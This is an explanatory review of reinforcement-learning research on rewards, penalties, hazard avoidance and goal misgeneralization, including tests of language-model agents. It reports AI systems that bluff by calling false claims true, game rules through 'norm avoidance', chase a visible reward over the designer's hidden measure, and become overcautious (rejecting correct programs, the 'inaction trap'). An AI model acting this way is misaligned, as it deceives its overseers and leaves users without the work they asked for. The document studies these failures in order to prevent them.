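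Ten models that had collapsed into bluffing still represented the difference between true and false claims, although their answers no longer reflected it. A linear probe fitted to the model before this training was applied to all ten. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But with its original cut-off, it labelled 55–98% of the false claims as true, as the models themselves now did.

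Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused a different error. Two code models earned *r* for reporting a bug with an input that exposed it, and *b* for calling a program correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised *pr*/*b* to 3, the models got better at catching bugs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

### A prize at the goal or a cost for every step

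In 1993 Koenig and Simmons compared how quickly a Q-learning agent learns to reach a goal under two reward designs. One gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gives a penalty of 1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. According to Sowerby and colleagues, Koenig and Simmons argued that if all the estimates start at zero, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but under the step penalty it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

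With the goal reward, every value estimate stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. The step cost instead pushes the estimate for each action the agent tries below zero, so it prefers untried actions and explores new states.

Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the effect on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. They measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. When the gap is larger, errors in the value estimates are less likely to change which action looks best. The smallest gap on the chain was about 0.0024 with the goal reward alone, 0.0485 with the step penalty alone, and 0.0509 with both.

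These figures follow from how much a wasted move lowers the discounted return at the far end of the chain, 59 steps from the goal. Under the goal reward, a wasted move delays the reward by one step, a loss of 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.0024. Under the step cost, it adds one more step cost at the end of the path, a loss of 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. When the two are combined, the losses add.

The shaping formula makes a step penalty of 1 on this chain equivalent to a reward of 20 at the goal, so the penalty produces a gap 20 times as large. Wiewiora's result also implies that an agent with step penalties and initial estimates of zero learns exactly like one with the larger reward and initial estimates of 20 for every action. The faster learning therefore comes from a larger reward and optimistic initial estimates, and is not evidence that the agent has learned to avoid something.

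Sowerby and colleagues also searched for good rewards in the small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. The original design gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for lava and a penalty of 0.04 for each step. Their search kept the lava penalty, cut the goal reward to 0.61 and nearly halved the step penalty. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 under the original design. Making the lava penalty larger relative to the goal reward sped up learning without changing the best policy.

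### Penalties along the way

Breaking some rules doesn't affect whether a task succeeds. An assistant that phones a company after hours may still settle a billing dispute, so a reward for settling it gives the assistant no reason to call only during business hours. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) keep the reward for success and add what they call penalising the path, which is a penalty each time a simple program detects a forbidden action.

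Li and Shi's training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns only from differences in their scores. If every attempt fails, a reward for success gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from it, but a penalty can still give careful attempts higher scores than careless ones. But when only the penalty differs between attempts, the easiest way for the model to improve its score is to stop acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

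In one experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters learned to prove theorems under five different training signals, with three runs for each. When the only signal was a penalty for each failed proof step, success fell to roughly zero in every run. When credit for progress was added to the penalty, two runs collapsed and the third reached full success. No run collapsed under the three signals that had no penalty. The success rates were noisy at this scale, so which runs collapsed is more reliable evidence than the exact rates.

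From these and other experiments, Li and Shi draw four rules for designers:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the reward for success as the main driver, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative.
4. Make sure that the agent tries the permitted alternative early in training, and that it cannot game the check.

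The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, mostly support these rules. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, training on success alone produced agents that solved the task and broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty without the credits or a few demonstrations of good behaviour did not reliably fix this, whereas the full method gave high success and almost no violations across five runs.

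One task shows why demonstrations can be necessary. The agent could change a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission; otherwise the change silently failed. The untrained model never read the access file, so rewards had nothing to reinforce, and every method that relied on them alone scored zero. A single demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%.

The fourth rule also led them to distrust learned judges. When they replaced the checking program with the model's own judgement of its behaviour, the model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained on these judgements committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained with the program.

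In a more realistic test, Li and Shi had an agent type commands into a real computer shell and penalised destructive ones, such as deleting whole directories. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The agent had not become passive, so its avoidance must have been at least somewhat selective. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the noise. With success that low, it isn't possible to tell from this test whether the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's success.

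Penalties alone need not lead to inaction if doing nothing is also penalised. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies agents that receive only aversive signals, and counts an agent as optimal if it eventually stops receiving them for good. In one example, a robot has to move boxes quickly and gets an aversive signal when it exceeds a time limit. It can avoid the signal only by moving the boxes, so it learns to pursue a goal entirely from penalties, and its actions have to depend on where the boxes are and where they should go.

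Ameloot's learning rule permanently rules out an action the first time it leads to an aversive signal, or to a situation in which every action is already ruled out. He illustrates the advantage with a choice between action *a*, which always gives a reward of 1, and action *b*, which gives 5 for 800 tries, then −10 for the next 800, and so on. Q-learning with a fixed learning rate changes its estimate of *b* at every switch, while Ameloot's rule rejects *b* at the first aversive signal. But the agent would go on avoiding *b* even if someone made it permanently safe, so its behaviour would no longer depend on the hazard that caused it.

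The size of a penalty is hard to choose because a small one may leave the hazard worth the risk and a large one may stop the agent acting. *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate a suitable penalty as it learns. In a grid with lava, the agent can earn a prize of 1 and loses 0.1 with each step. Whenever it enters the lava, it receives its current estimate of the penalty as the reward.

An agent may learn the wrong behaviour even from a penalty of the right size. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that penalising forbidden acts does not guarantee what a system learns. He describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games a rule, for instance by making the rule no longer apply. The agent then escapes the penalty but can still do what the designer meant to prevent. Alcaraz also distinguishes systems that add compliance and task reward into one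 number from systems that keep them separate so that compliance can take priority.

### Gains and penalties in separate channels

MaxPain is a design that keeps one set of value estimates for gains and another for penalties. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, describe it and develop a successor. The method first splits each reward *r* into a positive part *r*⁺ = max(*r*, 0) and a negative part *r*⁻ = min(*r*, 0). After a move from *s* to *s*′, it adjusts the two estimates towards these targets:

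Q⁺(*s*, *a*): *r*⁺ + γ max Q⁺(*s*′, *a*′)

Q⁻(*s*, *a*): *r*⁻ + γ min Q⁻(*s*′, *a*′)

The maximum and minimum run over the next actions *a*′, so Q⁺ estimates the gains from the most rewarding course of action, and Q⁻ estimates the penalties from the most painful one.

Because Q⁻ uses the minimum, it can be used to find hazards that the agent avoids. Suppose an agent is three moves from a pit with a penalty of 1, and γ is 0.9. If the agent never falls in, an ordinary critic predicts no penalty. Q⁻ is −0.81 for a step towards the pit, because it is calculated as if the agent will walk straight in. Q⁻ therefore doesn't predict what will actually happen to the agent.

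The system derives a goal-seeking policy π⁺, which favours high Q⁺, and a pain-avoiding policy π°, which favours Q⁻ close to zero. One way to combine them is to give π⁺ weight *w* and π° weight 1 − *w*. A system with *w* close to 1 could learn very accurately where the hazards are but hardly use that knowledge when choosing actions.

In MaxPain the two sets of estimates affect each other only through the agent's behaviour. Wang and Uchibe's successor links them during learning by making each policy the starting point for the other:

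π⁺(*a*|*s*) ∝ π°(*a*|*s*) exp(ηQ⁺(*s*, *a*))

π°(*a*|*s*) ∝ π⁺(*a*|*s*) exp(ηQ⁻(*s*, *a*))

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. A small η keeps each policy close to its companion, while a large η lets its own value estimates dominate. In the learning targets, a soft maximum with actions weighted by π° replaces the max for Q⁺, and a soft minimum with actions weighted by π⁺ replaces the min for Q⁻. Q⁻ still describes the most painful course when η is large, but when η is small it describes the penalties that the goal-seeking policy would meet on average. Linking the policies therefore makes the channels harder to interpret, since each now depends partly on the other's policy.

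The companion policies are unreliable early in training. In a grid with a prize of 1 and a collision penalty of 0.1, an overconfident goal-seeking policy stopped information about penalties from spreading, and the agent took risky shortcuts. Mixing each companion with a uniform policy reduced the problem, as did storing gain-related and penalty-related experience separately.

Wang and Uchibe then trained a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. Standard deep Q-learning, which uses a single reward, took the longest routes and collided most often. The linked system found routes about as efficient as those of an earlier two-channel system, and its collision rate was more stable, but it learned slightly more slowly at first.

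Constrained reinforcement learning separates the channels for a different purpose. It treats harm as a cost with a limit, and asks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within it. A common approach trains a reward critic and a cost critic, then favours actions with a high value of

V_reward − μV_cost,

where training raises μ while the cost is over the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The cost critic usually predicts costs under the agent's current policy, so its estimates, unlike MaxPain's Q⁻, fall as the agent becomes safer.

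Reward decomposition extends the idea to any number of channels, such as one for apples and one for monsters, whose values add up to the total. Comparing the channels can explain a choice. Suppose going left is worth 0.6 for apples and −0.1 for monsters, and going right is worth 0.9 and −0.7. The agent goes left because left has the higher total, 0.5 compared with 0.2. Right is better for apples by 0.3 but worse for monsters by 0.6, so the monsters account for the choice.

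These designs make the critic easier to interpret because the designer decides which rewards train each channel. But the policy may not use the channels as labelled. If a separate actor chooses the moves, it may respond to different features of the scene. If the agent takes the action with the highest total value across the channels, the channels do determine the move, but the "monster" channel may have learned to respond to a corner where monsters often appeared.

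A split by sign also fails to separate goal pursuit from hazard avoidance. A penalty on each step goes into the penalty channel even if its effect is to make the agent reach the goal sooner. A pit that ends the episode without a penalty affects only the gain channel, by preventing the agent from reaching the prize. Schemes G and H in the corridor are equivalent, yet they would fill opposite channels.

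### The frog that would not cross the river

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with a deliberately lopsided reward and tested whether they could detect the problem from its records. The agent played a version of *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log, to reach a lily pad. It earned 5,000 points for each arrival and lost 200 for each death, 1 for each step, and 300 when it ran out of its three lives.

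The study compared three agents. The "optimized" agent had well-tuned vision, and the "high-vision" agent saw cars from too far away. The "fear-water" agent had the same vision as the optimized agent but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river. After 2,000 training games, each agent played 2,000 test games.

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
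|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The fear-water agent never drowned and never reached a lily pad. It could cross the road but would not jump onto the logs. Cars usually killed it as it left the strip of grass beside the river.

The abstention threshold gives a rough idea of whether this was sensible. When the penalty is twice the prize (λ = 2), crossing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above two-thirds, ignoring the smaller penalties and discounting. With the ordinary penalty of 200, the threshold is about 4%. The optimized agent completed about 3.6 levels per game, and each level requires two frogs to arrive. That makes about 14,400 arrivals against 2,395 deaths in the river, a success rate of around 86%, so an agent with the same skill should have crossed even at the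 higher penalty.

The penalty may not be the only reason that the fear-water agent failed to learn this. Sequeira and Gervasio also started its value estimates at 0, instead of the optimistic 5,000 that encouraged the other agents to explore. They changed the penalty and the starting estimates together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The researchers recorded how often each agent visited each state, which actions it took there, and what values it assigned. They used these records to identify the most and least frequent situations and to measure how evenly the agent spread its choices among the actions, as a sign of uncertainty. They also identified local peaks and troughs, which are states whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that could follow, and traced the most likely paths from a trough to a peak.

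At the river's edge, the fear-water agent's value estimate for moving forward was far below its estimates for all the other actions. The agent stored these estimates in a table rather than a neural network and chose its actions from that table, so the low estimate explains why it stayed on the bank.

The measures were less helpful when Sequeira and Gervasio used them to select short video clips for people to watch. The 77 participants whose answers they analysed saw clips of all three agents side by side. Clips of frequent situations let participants rank the agents' overall ability correctly, but clips of value troughs made the fear-water agent's limitations look much like the others'. None of the selections helped participants identify that agent's specific trouble with the river, and they tended to think it needed practice everywhere equally. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the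 agent's monotonous behaviour, which contained few distinct moments to select.

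## What do the two kinds of policy do when the environment changes?

The table lists the predicted behavior of a pure goal-pursuer, which responds only to the goal, and a pure hazard-avoider, which responds only to hazards, under four changes to the environment. Most trained policies will respond to both, or depend on something else.

| Change | Goal-pursuer | Hazard-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard disappears | Goes to the goal as before | Has nothing left to steer by, so may wander, stop or repeat an old habit |
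| The hazard looks different | Goes to the goal, through the hazard if it is in the way | Doesn't recognise the hazard and may walk into it |
| The goal moves | Follows the goal | Acts as before and reaches the goal only by luck |
| The goal can be reached only past a hazard | Heads for the goal and risks the hazard | Stays away and never reaches the goal |

When the hazard-avoider misses the goal, the failure is usually useless but harmless. Failures become harmful when an agent enters a hazard. A goal-pursuer may do this whenever a hazard is in the way, and a hazard-avoider may do it when it doesn't recognise the hazard. This depends on the task, since a rescue robot that refuses to go near a fire could do harm by staying away.

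An agent can also do harm by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that has lost its skills risks only accidents, whereas one that keeps them but has the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both kinds of failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and collected repeated penalties, scoring far lower than an agent that moved at random. It could see its past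 rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. Although penalties had helped to train this policy, its actions depended on the partner and not on which spheres carried a penalty.

### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues' game of apples and monsters, is the clearest case of an agent that keeps seeking protection after the threat is gone. Shields earn no reward but destroy monsters, so the best policy focuses on shields while monsters remain and on apples once there are none.

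Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. They did ten training runs for each episode length, from different random starting points. Each run lasted at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had levelled off. They discarded the best and worst run for each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents saw the whole grid and the number of shields they were carrying, up to a maximum of ten.

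Monsters are almost always still on the board when a 25-step episode ends, so "always prefer shields to apples" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" score about equally well in training. In the longer test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters after about the first 25 steps, and the two rules then led to different behaviour. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes.

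The short-episode agents still ate apples, and their behaviour fell between the two rules. Longer training episodes removed the problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

The short-episode agents had enough information to learn the right rule, since they had earned points for apples and never for a shield. But the wrong rule also did well in training, and nothing in the process ruled it out.

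The agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were removed, even though shields were useful only because of the monsters. It was therefore to some extent pursuing shields, so its behavior wasn't strictly hazard avoidance as defined by what changes the actions. Shah and colleagues describe what it learned as "collect apples and shields". The only consequence was some uneaten apples, so the behavior was unhelpful rather than harmful. The researchers also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

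### Dodging hazards and missing the coin

In CoinRun, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained still avoided hazards when the environment changed, but its goal did not generalise. Hazards end the level but carry no penalty, so the 10-point reward for the coin was all that trained the agent to avoid them.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. In a further test, they made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to go where the coin used to be, although the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the random-coin case to explain goal misgeneralization,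 but describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with varied coin positions, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a new level.

It is harder to say whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better only because it avoided monsters and lava and got stuck less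 often, and so passed more coins.

Their comparison can't confirm this, because the baseline lacked both the ability to dodge and any attraction to the coin. A fairer comparison is an agent that dodges equally well but can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin. Their actual agent missed it somewhat less often, which suggests a weak attraction. But when Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed, so the coin had at most a small effect.

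Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which monsters stand between the agent and the rest of the level, with the coin close by. The standard agent stayed on the left and didn't approach. This matches the table's prediction for a hazard-avoider when the goal lies past a hazard. However, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end might also wait for the monsters to move.

A second agent jumped straight to the coin in that level. Its training used ACE, a proprietary method owned by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. ACE compared the training levels with 50 new ones that came without reward information, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person then chose between two images, one typical of each goal, and the agent trained on the chosen goal. It collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent that weighted both goals equally, without a human choice,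 collected 65.42%.

These experiments give only limited evidence that dodging generalises. The test levels had new layouts but the same kinds of hazard, with the same appearance and effect. The experimenters changed where the coin was placed but made no comparable change to the hazards.

### Keys, corners and colours

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in games without hazards. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Preventing the failure therefore took more variety in training than it did in CoinRun.

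In their keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed its inventory. The similarity to the hoarded shields suggests that an agent may go on collecting anything that reliably led to more reward in training, whether it served to avoid a loss or to make a gain.

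The learned goal can also depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To examine this result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew the objects and used a simpler 5-by-5 maze.

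Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Most of the agents were competent despite their different goals. A typical trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, compared with about 96 for a random agent.

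The explanation seems to lie in how a screen stores colour. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line equally well in training from its red value or its green value. An agent that relies on green will later go to a green line. On a plain black background, 100 new agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their preference between these lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured a yellow gem over a red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour or shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour value. Some of that apparent preference remains unexplained. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

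This limits what any study of a single network can establish. Even if researchers show that one network pursues the goal, another trained the same way may not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a claim about a model's behaviour may hold for one trained copy but not after retraining.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen.

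Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. They still valued features of the first goal after 3 million steps of training on the second, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. The mazes contained no hazards, so it is an open question whether avoidance would similarly persist through later training in a safer environment.

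### Varied hazards and a fixed goal

CoinRun's agent probably learned to dodge obstacles but not to seek the coin because of how its training levels varied. This is an inference from the results above, and none of these experiments tested it directly. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels with obstacles in different places. No fixed sequence of moves would get past all of them, so the agent had to respond to the obstacles. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right worked as well as looking for it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when they are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

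The same explanation fits Monster Gridworld. In the short episodes, the monsters' positions varied but at least one monster was almost always on the board, so the agents had to respond to where the monsters were but rarely to whether there were any.

If this is right, neither seeking nor avoiding generalises better by nature. An agent trained with a varied goal and fixed hazards should head for the goal wherever it is, but walk into hazards that have moved. If both stay fixed during training, the agent may not learn to respond to either. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent got stuck when either was moved. Its policy was a decision tree, which, unlike a neural network, is a series of simple tests on the observation that a person can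 read. The tree showed in advance that the agent hadn't learned the general goal, and the new layouts confirmed it.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers can vary the goal in training only if they realise it needs to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a way to find the important variations automatically. Suppose every maze contains a piece of cheese worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99 points per maze. Ordinary training maximises this average, so it does little to correct the policy.

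Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. The corner policy has a regret of 0 on most levels, but a regret of 1 on most of the rare levels where the cheese is not in the corner. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. The rare levels then make up much of the training, and going to the corner stops working.

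Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that returns range from 0 to 1 and that training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best. They prove that maximising average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one make up no more than a share ε of training. They also prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is within ε of optimal for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

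In practice the adversary is imperfect. The experiments used three games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. For ordinary training to succeed, about 10% of levels had to separate the two goals in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest method also edited levels to create similar ones, and used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

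Most real tasks have no algorithm that calculates the best possible return, so the practical versions estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. This worked badly in the keys-and-chests game, where the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the method underestimated what was possible there and didn't select those levels often enough.

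The approach also assumes that designers can produce the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them. None of the three games contained a hazard, but in principle regret should be high for needless caution as well as recklessness. An agent that gathers shields on a board without monsters misses apples that another policy would have collected, so its regret is high. Training for the highest worst-case return lacks this advantage, because the adversary can concentrate on levels where every policy does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such training can still produce the wrong goal.

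### Hazards that were never in training

An adversary that chooses among the available levels can't prepare an agent for a hazard that none of them contains. Researchers have often used lava to study this problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes one in which the lava is in a different place in the test than in training. In the same year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design to handle terrain that is missing from training. Their agent treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If none of those contained lava, the reward function gives the agent almost no evidence about whether lava is very good or disastrous, so an agent that plans cautiously will go around it.

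*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same idea. An agent learns the reward from someone else's behaviour, then finds a tile of unknown value on the shortest route to its goal. Using its average estimate of the reward, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round it is worth 5.2, so the agent crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate to allow for uncertainty, crossing is worth only 2.7, and it goes round.

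A hazard that the agent has rarely observed causes similar trouble. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) simulates a car that can drive 91 steps through a hazardous pass or take a 136-step detour. The pass has twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, so a crossing fails about 13.5% of the time (1 − 0.988¹²). The car learns from a fixed set of past observations. An agent that used its single best estimate of the danger always took the pass. An agent with a risk-averse decision rule still took the pass when it had 67 observations of the hazard, took it in 73% of runs with 90, and was safe only with 167 or more.

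This happens because each observation has a 1.2% chance of containing a crash, so 67 observations contain fewer than one crash on average. The agent's best estimate can easily be that the pass is safe, and a risk-averse rule then gives it no reason to avoid the pass. An agent that instead considered a whole set of estimates compatible with the data was safe at every number of observations.

Such agents avoid a hazard that has never harmed them because their designers made them cautious about the unknown. The same caution would steer them away from an unfamiliar tile that was harmless or even valuable. Shah and colleagues raise this objection to methods that keep many candidate goals and act only when all of them agree. These methods can be too conservative, so that the agent does nothing useful in situations where it might otherwise have done harm.

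Training can still reduce the worst failures when a hazard is rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used grids in which only about 0.15% of layouts had traps. Further training for reward cut the worst regret on new layouts by a factor of 2.6, while training the agent to make its worst failures easier to forecast cut it by a factor of 3.5.

### Language-model agents

Language models are trained on text that mentions lava, so they may recognise it as a hazard without ever having encountered it as agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and gave them to four models from 2025 without stating the goal or the rewards. On the shifted-lava grid, where the best possible score is about 40, the models averaged between −55 and −7.

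These models are now well behind the best current models, so the kind of mistake they make matters more than their scores. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava and looked for the gap, but it wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap and moved up into the lava. Its written reasoning suggests that it was trying to avoid the lava and failed for lack of skill. Its moves alone would look the same if it had ignored the lava.

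Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward, and these learned to handle the shifted lava. On another grid, an island surrounded by water, most of them learned to head for the water instead of the goal. Entering the water or the goal ends the episode, which probably led the models to confuse the two. The models also lost a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but other runs of the same model did not.

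Behaviour that looked safe could also have the wrong cause. In a third grid, stepping on a certain tile may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. After being shut down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

Shah and colleagues give an older example of a language model taking an unnecessary precaution. They showed the model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Asking first had been necessary in every example, so the examples didn't show when to stop asking. The task had no hazard or penalty, but Gopher's behavior resembled that of the agents that kept collecting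 shields.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), language models write their own rules for avoiding hazards. Each model plans its moves, receives a bare warning for each unsafe step, and then revises a written list of rules. Its weights don't change, and only the list carries over between rounds. In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing it into a corner gives a visible score of 45 but only 35 on the designer's hidden measure, while a safe detour gives 43 on both. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash typically took the detour. Without them, the models reflected on the visible reward alone and usually pushed the box into the corner. One rule they wrote without warnings was "Never move away from the goal's direction."

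Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score fell by an average of 15% across five grids. The largest fall, from 41 to 17, was in a grid with a penalised tile on the shortest route. An agent that crosses the tile scores 17, so the false alarms seem to have hidden the real hazard there rather than made the agent too cautious.

No one seems to have published a case of a language-model agent that keeps avoiding a hazard after the hazard has been removed. This would be simple to test in Gallego's set-up, by making a dangerous cell harmless once the model has written a rule against entering it and checking whether the rule survives later rounds. The rule might well survive, because an agent that obeys it never enters the cell and so never finds out that the cell is safe. An agent pursuing a goal that has been removed, by contrast, finds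 out as soon as it reaches the place where the goal used to be.

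## What do an agent's value estimates show about what it seeks and avoids?

A critic's output rises when the agent's prospects improve and falls when they worsen, so it is a natural place to look for what the agent seeks and avoids. In CoinRun, only the coin earns a reward, so the critic in effect estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time it will take. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues analyzed this estimate to find which objects on the screen raised it and which lowered it.

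### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

The network passes a 64-by-64-pixel image through five convolutional layers, which detect patterns at each position on the screen. Hilton and colleagues worked with the third layer because they found the others much harder to interpret. That layer has 32 channels, and each channel records where on the screen one pattern appears.

They first used integrated gradients to divide the critic's output among the activations in this layer. Let *A* be the layer's activations for one frame, and let *F* be the rest of the network, from this layer up to the critic's output. The contribution of each activation is

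*A* × ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*) dα,

where the gradient ∇*F* measures how sensitive the output is to that activation as α rises from 0 to 1.

They did this for a few thousand frames, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the 32 channels to a handful of features. This method approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. It can't handle negative numbers, so they separated the positive contributions from the negative ones and gave it both. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels. They named each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most.

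Asking for four features produced one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for anything moving right, including the agent.

Coins usually raised the critic's estimate and buzzsaws lowered it, as two of the network's mistakes illustrate. In one frame, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. In another, it mistook the agent, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The supposed coin was next to a wall, as every real coin was in training, so the first mistake doesn't show that a coin elsewhere would raise the estimate.

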